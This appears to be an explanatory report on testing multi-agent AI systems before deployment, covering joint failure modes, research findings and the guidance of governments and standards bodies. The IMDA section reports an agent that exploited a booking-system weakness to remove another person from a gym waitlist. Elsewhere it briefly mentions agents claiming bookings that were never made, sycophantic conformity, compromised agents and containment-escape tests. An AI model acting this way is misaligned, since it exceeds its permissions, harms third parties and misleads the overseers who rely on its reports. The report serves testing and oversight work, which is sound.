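# Testing multi-agent AI systems before deployment: robustness, transparency and traceability

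## What does it mean to test a multi-agent AI system before deployment?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents whose actions or messages affect one another. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) together with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and one agent often passes its work on to another. Testing a multi-agent system before deployment means running the whole group in conditions close to actual use and collecting evidence about its behaviour before customers or money depend on it. This includes testing each agent individually, but those tests are not enough, because agents that are safe on their own can still be unsafe as a group.

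How common these groups are depends on what one counts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes setups of several cooperating agents as common and cites Stability Solutions, a company that runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found less deliberate use in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. The organisations they consulted had plenty of agents in mid-2026 but rarely connected them on purpose, with coding assistants as the main exception. However, agents working for different employees can interact through a shared calendar, document or codebase, so an organisation can have a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

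### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Two kinds of software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness and the scaffold, turn it into an agent. The harness repeatedly converts the model's output into an action, such as a database query, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to outside services. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight for a meeting. The model writes a short plan, the harness runs a search, the results show the cheapest flight lands an hour too late, and the model writes a different search.

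This loop separates an agent from a fixed workflow, in which programmers set the steps in advance and the model only fills them in. A tester can list a workflow's steps and check each one, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. Because language models pick their words partly at random, two runs from the same starting point can take different steps, so one successful run is weak evidence that the agent works reliably.

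Agents also differ in how much damage they could do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps. The two vary independently. A software agent that can search every file in a company but change none of them can choose most of its own steps and still have a fairly limited worst case. If the same agent could also release code to customers, the worst case would be more serious, even though the model had not changed.

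### How agents work together

Two agents are linked if one can affect the other through any channel, such as messages or a folder that both can write to. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes several typical arrangements of these links.

In the most orderly arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task among specialist agents and combines their results. In a research pipeline, for example, one specialist might search the literature while another writes prototype code. The specialists usually do not see the whole task, so they would struggle to notice if the orchestrator divided it badly.

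A group of peers has no such centre. The agents, which often have different specialities or instructions, exchange messages about a common problem and are supposed to reach an answer together. An operator might use peers to diagnose a complicated breakdown in a power network, where electrical, software and weather explanations all need to be considered. The appeal is the range of viewpoints, though Reid and colleagues warn that such groups are prone to groupthink.

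Independent agents that interact in a shared environment are an even looser case. Each agent has its own lasting job. A personnel agent, a finance agent and an IT agent may all help set up a new employee, but they may also compete for the same budget or computing capacity. Different departments may have installed them at different times, without anyone designing them to work as a group.

Actual systems mix these forms, and some are simple sequences in which each agent's output is the next agent's input. A system can also have more agents than designs, because an organisation can run many copies of one agent, each with its own context. Where a tester can start depends on the arrangement. With an orchestrator, a tester can start with the division of the task and each handoff (the passing of a task, message or result from one agent to another). Among peers, the starting point is the conversation,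 and in a shared environment it is whatever several agents can read, change or use up.

### Robustness, transparency, traceability and explainability

Testing a system means testing it for specific properties, and official vocabularies treat several of the relevant ones as distinct. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "accountable and transparent" separately from "explainable and interpretable". The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, in the edition sold by Standards Australia (2023), has separate headings for robustness, explainability and transparency. These distinctions have practical consequences for groups of agents.

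Robustness is how far a system keeps working acceptably under faults, changed conditions or attack. A group of agents can recover from every fault that testers introduce even if its owner discloses nothing about it, keeps no usable records and does not know why it recovered.

Transparency is the availability of accurate information about what a system is, what it can do and what it did. A company might publish an honest account of its agents, their tools and their overall error rates, and a single garbled message could still make the system fail. There could also be no record of who authorised a payment and no explanation of why the agents made it.

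Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which steps, agents and principals led to an outcome. A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. A system with a complete log can still be very fragile, and the log may be confidential or may not help readers understand what happened.

Explainability of joint behaviour is the ability to give a person a correct account of why a group of agents acted as it did. Engineers who have rerun a small system many times may be able to explain why it tends to approve doubtful invoices, even if the system is brittle, its design is secret and the logs lack the detail needed to reconstruct any single approval. A language model can write a fluent but incorrect summary of what a group of agents did. Even the reasoning a model writes out before acting does not always match the actual basis for its action.

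### Testing a model, an agent and a system

The simplest test of a model consists of a prompt, an answer and a rule for grading the answer. But an evaluation of an agent tests the model and its harness together, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent built on a model that scores well may therefore still perform poorly, and a change of harness calls for new tests even if the model stays the same.

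Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything that happened in an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, a booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, even though the airline's database contains no reservation. Graders can check either the transcript or the outcome.

To test a multi-agent system, an organisation has to assemble all the agents in the configuration it intends to deploy and let them interact over many rounds in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. NIST treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole socio-technical system, including people and procedures, which seems right for groups of agents. The sandbox should therefore also include the agents' tools, their permissions and any memory they share, where one agent can leave something that changes what another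 does a week later.

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, uses AI agents to answer staff questions from internal data. The main worry was that employees might obtain information they had no right to see. According to IMDA, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the system by logging in through accounts with restricted access and holding long conversations that used indirect questions to move towards forbidden subjects, for example from property matters to a hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. Testing the language model alone could not have shown whether the system leaked data, because whether an answer is a leak depends on the user's access rights.

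Monitoring and human reviewers are easier to forget. Many organisations rely on a person to approve consequential actions, so their case for safety depends partly on that person noticing mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest testing this by slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. Cutting a reviewer's time per case from ten minutes to twenty seconds changes the system being tested, even if the agents stay the same.

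The system's boundary can also change as agents and links are added or removed during operation, so a test result applies to one configuration at one time. A sensible rule of thumb is to count anything whose replacement could change the outcome as part of the system, and to record what the test left out.

### Who can test what

An organisation can assemble a whole system for testing only if it controls all of it. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three governance tiers, according to the weakest common control over any two interacting agents.

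Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It can read all the logs, stop any agent and rebuild the group in a sandbox, so it can test everything described so far. The organisation usually gets the language model from an outside vendor, which limits what it can learn about the model's training, but it can still test how the model behaves in the system.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they may set among themselves or accept from an intermediary such as an online marketplace. Automated purchasing is moving towards this arrangement. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, although the suppliers' negotiators are still human. Each organisation can test its own agents thoroughly, but it can't test the whole system alone because it has no access to the other organisations'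 agents. The shared rules can require joint tests in a common sandbox. Without joint tests, an organisation has to build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, perhaps from copies of its own, and the usefulness of the results depends on how closely those imitations match the real agents.

Open environments have no common authority, and an agent may meet counterparts of unknown origin. The deploying organisation can still pose as a hostile counterpart and attack its own agent. It can also run containment tests, in which testers act as the agent's own model and try to break out of the limits around it. But it cannot list everyone the agent will meet, and the environment keeps changing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a reservation agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens for scarce slots.

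This affects what a test can show. Testers can examine whether an agent is capable of an action, or whether it has a propensity to take that action in actual use. Organisations often most want to know about propensity, but measuring it requires reproducing the conditions of use accurately. The less an organisation knows about the other agents, the more it has to rely on capability tests and plan for the worst its agent could do or suffer.

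The tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy its system, but it can change without any decision by the organisation. For example, a help desk designed for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends an AI agent to ask questions for them.

### An illustration: one claim at an insurer

In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched a multi-agent system in Australia for claims over food that spoils during power cuts. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven agents that handle planning, data security, coverage, weather, fraud, the payout amount and a final audit, after which a person decides on payment. The company reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that total processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from around seven days to less than one.

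As an illustration, a fictional insurer uses a simplified system with an orchestrator and four other agents, which handle intake, document reading, fraud checks and payment. All five can read a shared claim file. Only the payment agent can send instructions to the bank, and a human claims officer must approve any payment above $1,000. A monitoring program records every step and alerts staff when an agent attempts something outside its permissions.

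A policyholder reports that a burst pipe has ruined a laptop and a rug, and claims $1,840. The intake agent turns the web form into a structured record with a claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of attachments. The orchestrator opens the claim file and passes the attachments to the document-reading agent, which finds a receipt for $1,290, another for $550 and a plumber's report that confirms the date of the leak. The fraud-check agent compares the receipts with those in earlier claims, finds no match and returns a low risk score with its reasons. The orchestrator then hands the claim to the payment agent, which subtracts the policy's $300 excess. The remaining $1,540 is over the limit, so the payment agent places the claim in the officer's queue with a one-page summary. The officer approves it, and the payment agent instructs the bank.

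A test of the model might check whether it can read a blurred receipt. A test of the document-reading agent would check whether the right figures end up in the claim file. Only a test of the whole system can show whether a wrong figure in the file would reach the bank, which depends partly on whether the officer looks at the receipts or just at the summary.

Since the insurer deploys all five agents, the claim falls under singular governance and the insurer can run all of these tests itself. That changes if the document-reading agent sends a query about the plumber's report and an agent at the plumbing firm replies. The insurer then no longer controls every agent that handles the claim, and its sandbox no longer contains the whole system.

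## Why can agents that pass their own tests fail together?

When testers examine one agent, they have to simulate the rest of the system. They write the messages the agent receives, supply its documents and keep everything else fixed. In a group, other agents write those messages, which can be wrong, ambiguous or out of date. So five agents can each get excellent results in individual tests and still handle insurance claims badly together.

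Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes six ways that agents that pass their own tests can fail together: cascading errors, failed communication, the shared weaknesses of similar models, conformity, wrong assumptions about other agents, and conflicting objectives. None requires an attacker, and all can occur in a company that controls every agent.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Cascading errors start with the uneven abilities of language models, which can analyse a market well and then misread a simple chart. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space in three states. A person would probably have asked why demand had risen tenfold, but language model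 agents tend to accept such a figure and act on it.

The purchasing agent in this story could have passed all its tests. They would check whether it orders the right materials for a given forecast, and it did so with the forecast it received. An accuracy test with clean inputs misses the problem because it never requires the agent to judge whether its input is reliable.

Small error rates add up across agents. Suppose each of the five agents at the fictional insurer from the previous section contributes one step to a claim and gets that step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that the whole claim is right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, which leaves about 96 faulty claims in every 1,000.

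Suppose a checker reviews each finished claim and staff fix whatever it flags. A checker that catches 80% of the faulty claims cuts the failure rate from 9.6% to 1.9%. Without a checker, the insurer would have to raise each agent's accuracy from 98% to about 99.6% to get the same result. But if the checker tends to miss the same errors as the other agents and catches only 30% of the faulty claims, the failure rate falls only to 6.7%. The failure rate is (1 − pⁿ)(1 − d), where n is the number of steps, p is the accuracy at each step and d is the share of faulty claims the checker catches.

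*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a similar theorem. A group of n agents with independent errors fails at most n times as often as one agent, and a central agent that detects errors lowers that factor. For the insurer without a checker, the factor is 9.6 divided by 2, or 4.8.

The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If every agent instead gets the same 2% of claims wrong, perhaps those with handwritten receipts, the chain fails only 2% of the time. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts, but they also make checking less effective, because the checker is likely to get the same claims wrong too. The insurer can't work out either effect from five separate accuracy scores, because it needs to know which claims each agent gets wrong.

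An accurate message can also do damage. In another example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but not ready for a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally, so demand surges and the substation fails again. A tester who compared the first agent's message with the engineering facts would pass it. The second agent would also pass a test that used a clear briefing. The misunderstanding appears only when the second agent receives the first agent's actual message.

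*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) explains mathematically why handoffs can lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M a message written from C for another agent. Then I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than C does, because an agent with C could write M itself and continue from there.

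However, this argument assumes that a single agent would make perfect use of C. Models often overlook things in long or cluttered inputs, so a second agent that works from a good summary may do better than one agent that has to read everything. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that finds new information, such as a document that the first agent never saw.

### Agents with the same blind spots

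A common response to unreliable agents is to use several and let them vote. Suppose three agents read a receipt, each is wrong 2% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong only about 0.12% of the time, but if all three misread the same receipts, the majority is wrong 2% of the time, as often as a single agent.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank's fraud detection system made of five specialised agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. An ordinary benchmark score would not have revealed this weakness, because it shows how many errors each agent makes but not which cases it gets wrong.

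Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared failures than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, the first with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the second with 349 models and 12,032 questions. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on many correct answers anyway. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with about 13%.

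Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options tempt everyone, including people. But whatever their cause, shared errors are a problem for an organisation that relies on one model to catch another's mistakes.

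*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger figures for forecasting. Over 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some of this correlation would appear among any competent forecasters, because a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction, so the leaderboard results are probably better evidence of shared weaknesses.

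### Agreement that outruns the evidence

Similar models can make the same mistake without communicating, whereas conformity develops when agents interact. One agent states a claim confidently, the next goes along with it, and the growing majority puts more pressure on the rest. Reid and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. In their example, a panel of agents at a consulting firm plans a product launch. One agent argues early for social media advertising, the others agree, and the final plan leaves out the trade shows and business partnerships that would have suited the market better. Testing each agent's planning separately would not reveal this problem.

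*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a simple model of when discussion helps. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. Discussion lowers the agents' average accuracy whenever that accuracy starts above a/(a + b).

Suppose a round of discussion corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 5% of the right ones. The threshold is then 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 65% after one round, but agents that start at 98% fall to about 93.5%. The model treats these two rates as fixed, although an agent presumably gives way more easily to a large majority than to a single peer. Still, it shows how discussion could lower accuracy most among agents with excellent individual scores.

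Debates between actual models show something similar. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of open-weight models (models anyone can download) attempt 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial problems and programming. They analysed the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that ended with a right one.

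Individual mistakes did not distinguish failed debates from successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both, and 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error. But premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones, and a wrong framing of the problem persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Part of this contrast is true by definition, since a debate that ends wrongly has not recovered from its mistakes. However, Pitre and colleagues did conceal the outcome in the labelling prompt.

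Many of the failures emerged in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Sometimes one agent had the correct answer and the group discarded it. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, because the agents made fewer reasoning errors but discarded correct minority answers more often. Letting the agents look up evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

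### Wrong assumptions and conflicting objectives

Agents also need some idea of what the others know and are about to do. Reid and colleagues call the lack of this "deficient theory of mind", after the psychological term for understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. In their example, a retailer's forecasting agent notices a viral trend for old games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand. An inventory agent orders stock, assuming prices will stay the same. A pricing agent, working from the same forecast, raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. The inventory and pricing agents each made a decision that would have been sensible if the other had done nothing. Single-agent tests check decisions under that same condition, so the two agents could both pass.

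Agents may also fail to share what only they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden-profile task, in which no agent has all the relevant evidence and the group has to pool it. Agents built on an open-weight model debated the question and scored worse than random guessing among the four options. When agents work for different principals, they may not even know what the others can do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that arise from separate principals and private information, including cases where the rest of the team never discovers an agent's useful capabilities.

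Agents' objectives can conflict even when the agents understand each other. Suppose the insurer rewards its intake agent for speed and its fraud-check agent for missing as little fraud as possible. The intake agent can save time by passing on incomplete claims, and the fraud-check agent can avoid missing fraud by flagging almost every claim. Both meet their targets, but the claims officer's queue grows. A test that scores each agent on its own target would give both high scores.

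How the agents are arranged affects which failures are most likely. Errors can cascade and agents can misunderstand each other wherever they pass work on, including under an orchestrator. Conformity is a greater danger among agents that discuss a problem as peers. Reid and colleagues expect conflicting objectives to cause the most trouble among independent agents that interact for a long time, and to become a bigger risk as agents get better at pursuing their own goals.

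### What goes wrong in actual runs

Most of the examples so far are invented. To study failures in actual runs, researchers often start from the 2025 Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It is based on a study of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. The categories were revised over several rounds until annotators applied them consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study also produced a language model grader to apply the labels to more traces (the linked records of each run).

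MAST contains 14 failure modes in three groups. Specification failures come from how people set up the system or task, for example when an agent disobeys the task's requirements. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification. Verification failures occur when the system does not check its result properly. The high kappa is evidence that trained people can recognise these categories, but it does not show that a label identifies the cause of a failure.

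The MAST categories still fit newer systems reasonably well. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies them to failed runs by agents that can consult a stronger model. The most common problems were ignored input from another agent and incorrect verification. Agents ignored advice much more often in software repair than in customer service tests.

MAST is less complete as a list of possible failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with failures reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs. About 63% of those failures were of types that MAST does not include, and in a closer look at 50 of them, the share was 78%. The GitHub reports cover problems in building, connecting and maintaining the software around agents, while MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. A tester who uses only MAST would therefore probably miss many ordinary software failures.

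### When several agents do better than one

These failures would matter less if groups usually performed much better than single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger comparisons, tested 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks covering web research, finance, planning, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Each arrangement had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget.

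| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Error amplification in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Isolated agents whose outputs are joined | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with links between specialists | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17 for isolated agents in the last column is an estimate, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that isolated agents fail 17 times as often as one agent. When Kim, Gu and colleagues compare the rates at which tasks fail, they put the increase at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the average success rates of the three groups whose agents communicate are very close to that of one agent. Amplification also didn't significantly predict performance on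 its own once they accounted for other factors. The results still support some form of checking between agents.

The averages don't show how much results differ between tasks. In financial analysis, an orchestrator with specialists raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel before the orchestrator combined their findings. In a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, every group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One agent working alone crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the materials. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

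Across all tasks, the average effect of using several agents was −0.3%. Groups also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, which Kim, Gu and colleagues consider their most robust result. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences in those results mean little.

In many other comparisons, researchers give the group more computing power than the single agent and then credit the gain to teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies for this problem. Of 123 comparisons in which a group beat one attempt by a single agent, 53 no longer favoured the group when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them. In one of the audited studies, a debate between five agents was right more often than a single attempt (71.5% against 67.0%), but less often than a simple vote over the five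 agents' answers before the debate (74.7%).

Tran and Kiela reached a similar conclusion by giving single agents and groups equal budgets for reasoning text. On questions that require several linked facts, the single agent generally matched or beat five group designs. In one exception, with a budget of 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% as a sequence of agents on one set of questions. Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's budget controls were loose enough to make groups look better than they were.

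There is also good evidence that agents working together can outperform a single agent. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares methods at up to about 20 times the computing power of a single attempt. Repeated attempts by one agent peaked at 68.7% accuracy and debate at 70.0%. A mixture of agents, in which later layers of models combine earlier answers, reached 71.4% and was still improving. The mixture used five models, so some of its lead may come from their variety.

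Larger gains appear where a computer can check the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and prove them correct. One of its systems divides a proof into smaller goals and shares progress among the agents. With GPT-5, giving more computing power to one copy of this system worked better than starting a second copy until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, starting a second copy became the better choice at about 22 calls.

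In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then had a team of 1,000 agents reproduce it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the proof with the new models took 30 hours. A team of this size would fail if uncorrected errors accumulated as they do in the insurance example. They don't accumulate here because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whichever model wrote it. Its detection rate is therefore close to 100%, and it shares none of the agents' blind spots.

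Better models should remove some of these failures. A model that reads charts correctly starts fewer cascades, and an agent that asks what "stable" means avoids a blackout. Pitre and colleagues studied debates between models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the failure rates they found are probably too high for current systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents already work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs. They still have trouble working as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

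But greater capability helps with some problems more than others. More accurate models make fewer errors, though other accurate models are more likely to make the same ones. Agents that are better at pursuing their objectives may also conflict more often. Much therefore depends on whether something other than a similar model can check the result. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that programs can verify much of the work in software engineering, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. Deciding whether a plumber's report is genuine is more like legal work, and an insurer that uses another language model to do it may get the checker that catches 30% of errors when it expected 80%.

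## What do governments and standards bodies ask organisations to test and record?

Official guidance broadly agrees that organisations should test their agents before deployment, prepare for attacks, keep records and test again when something changes. The guidance written for groups of agents also recommends testing the whole group, but none of it is legally binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they don't mention groups of agents.

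The most detailed advice on groups of agents comes from Australia and Singapore. Reid and colleagues wrote two reports, in July 2025 and August 2026, with Australian government funding. Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its governance framework in May 2026 and added a testing kit in October. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance in May 2026, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) summarised in a public notice.

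| | Test the whole system | Test against attack | Keep logs | Explain behaviour | Test again | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, in a sandbox over many rounds | Yes, including for leaks between agents | All actions and handoffs | Check whether reviewers can reconstruct a run | Periodic checks of human review | None |
| Singapore | Yes, agents individually and together | Yes, including the effects of one compromised agent | Each step and each exchange between agents | Tell users what agents can do and whom to contact | Continuously, with a review after changes | Voluntary |
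| Six cybersecurity agencies | Not in the summary | Threat modelling and security assessments | Continuous monitoring | Not in the summary | Regular security assessments | Advisory |
| European Union | Yes, but with no separate rule for groups | Systems must resist attack | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Instructions for deployers, and explanations for some people affected | New assessment after a substantial modification | Binding for high-risk systems |

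### Singapore's framework and testing kit

IMDA asks organisations to test agents individually and together. The joint tests should cover behaviour that only appears when agents interact, such as competition, and the effects on other agents when an attacker takes over one. IMDA added the account of multi-agent risks in version 1.5 of its guidance, which incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

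The framework suggests testing whether agents complete the task accurately, follow the organisation's policies (including rules about when to ask a person for approval), use the right tools in the right way, and cope with errors and unusual cases. The test environment should be as close to actual use as possible, although IMDA warns against giving agents access too early to tools that affect the real world. Testers should also repeat the tests on varied data and make small changes to the inputs, because some serious failures are rare.

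IMDA recommends examining the whole workflow as well as the final output. In one of its case studies, Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out what to do) showed that it sometimes treated those details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had. These mistakes need different corrections, and a tester who saw only the completed form could not have told them apart.

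After deployment, organisations should log each step and each exchange between agents, give priority to risky actions such as payments, and prevent anyone from deleting the record of a failure. They should also decide in advance which changes require a review. IMDA's examples include a new model, a modified tool, a different business context, worse performance and a new legal requirement. A small prompt edit might need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy might need a full one.

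The framework is voluntary. Conventus Law describes it as an addition to Singapore's existing non-binding frameworks.

When Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, its digital ministry promised separate guidelines for testing agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). These would build on IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which gives voluntary guidelines for simpler applications such as chatbots. The agent guidelines appeared on 14 October 2026 as the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*.

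The new kit has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Testers check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way and whether it stayed within its permissions. They also check whether the safeguards work (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and plans to update the kit as practice develops.

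The head of IMDA, Ng Cher Pong, gave an example of why the steps an agent takes matter as well as the result. Someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and used it to remove another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent got the booking could have missed the problem.

Singapore has also begun to accredit companies that test AI systems for others. The first five include Knovel Engineering, which tested City Developments' staff assistant for data leaks. Accreditation lasts one year. It covers specific kinds of testing, so a customer with a multi-agent system has to ask whether a company's accreditation covers testing such systems.

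### The Australian reports and the joint security guidance

Reid and colleagues go into more detail than IMDA about how groups of agents fail and who can prevent it. They recommend starting in a small sandbox, moving to increasingly realistic tests, and introducing faults where agents exchange work or use shared services. They also recommend logging which individual agent took each action. If an insurer runs ten copies of its fraud-check agent, for example, the log should show which copy cleared a claim.

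On explanation, they suggest testing the people who oversee the agents. An organisation picks some completed runs and asks reviewers to work out what happened, why it happened and where someone could have intervened. It then measures how accurate the reviewers were and how long they took. Nothing in the other documents comes as close to testing whether people can understand the agents' joint behaviour.

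The Australian government funded this advice but has not adopted it as policy. The 2026 report carries a disclaimer that it does not commit the government to any course of action, and its stated scope excludes policy recommendations. A company doesn't break any rule by ignoring the advice, but ordinary privacy, consumer and financial law still applies to what its agents do.

The joint guidance from the six cybersecurity agencies is called *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. CISA published it with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's summary highlights four groups of recommendations:

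- Manage the risks of agents within existing cybersecurity frameworks.
- Limit agents' autonomy, and in particular their access to sensitive data and critical systems.
- Use several layers of defence, strong identity management and robust oversight.
- Model likely threats, monitor continuously and carry out regular security assessments.

These recommendations would limit the damage from an attacker or an agent with too many permissions. They would do less to address the failures described in the previous section, which can happen without an attacker. CISA lists emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability among the risks, but an agent that misreads a receipt stays within its permissions, so a security assessment could miss the error.

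### The planned US overlay

The United States has no official guideline for testing groups of agents that compares with Singapore's, but NIST plans to publish security controls for them. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* adapts SP 800-53, a long-standing catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one type of system and explains how to apply them. NIST proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

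As of 20 October 2026, NIST listed no draft of the multi-agent overlay. It had published a concept paper for the whole project in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The outline is a discussion draft, which comes before the first public draft, and it does not cover agents.

NIST also renamed the project on 20 October, from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September had required federal departments to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name may mislead people who search for the documents, because the overlays still cover ordinary language model assistants and agents.

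The multi-agent overlay could eventually have considerable influence. US federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53 to their information systems, so they and their suppliers would have a strong reason to use it. The project aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so the overlay should help with stolen credentials and forged messages between agents. However, it may do little to stop a group of non-malicious agents from persuading each other to abandon a correct answer.

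### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its strictest requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The fictional insurer's system for burst pipes and damaged laptops is probably outside these categories. The system would be high-risk if the insurer used the same models and software to set health insurance premiums.

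The EU AI Act divides most duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. An insurer that builds a system for its own use is both. Companies that breach the main obligations for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under other articles, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

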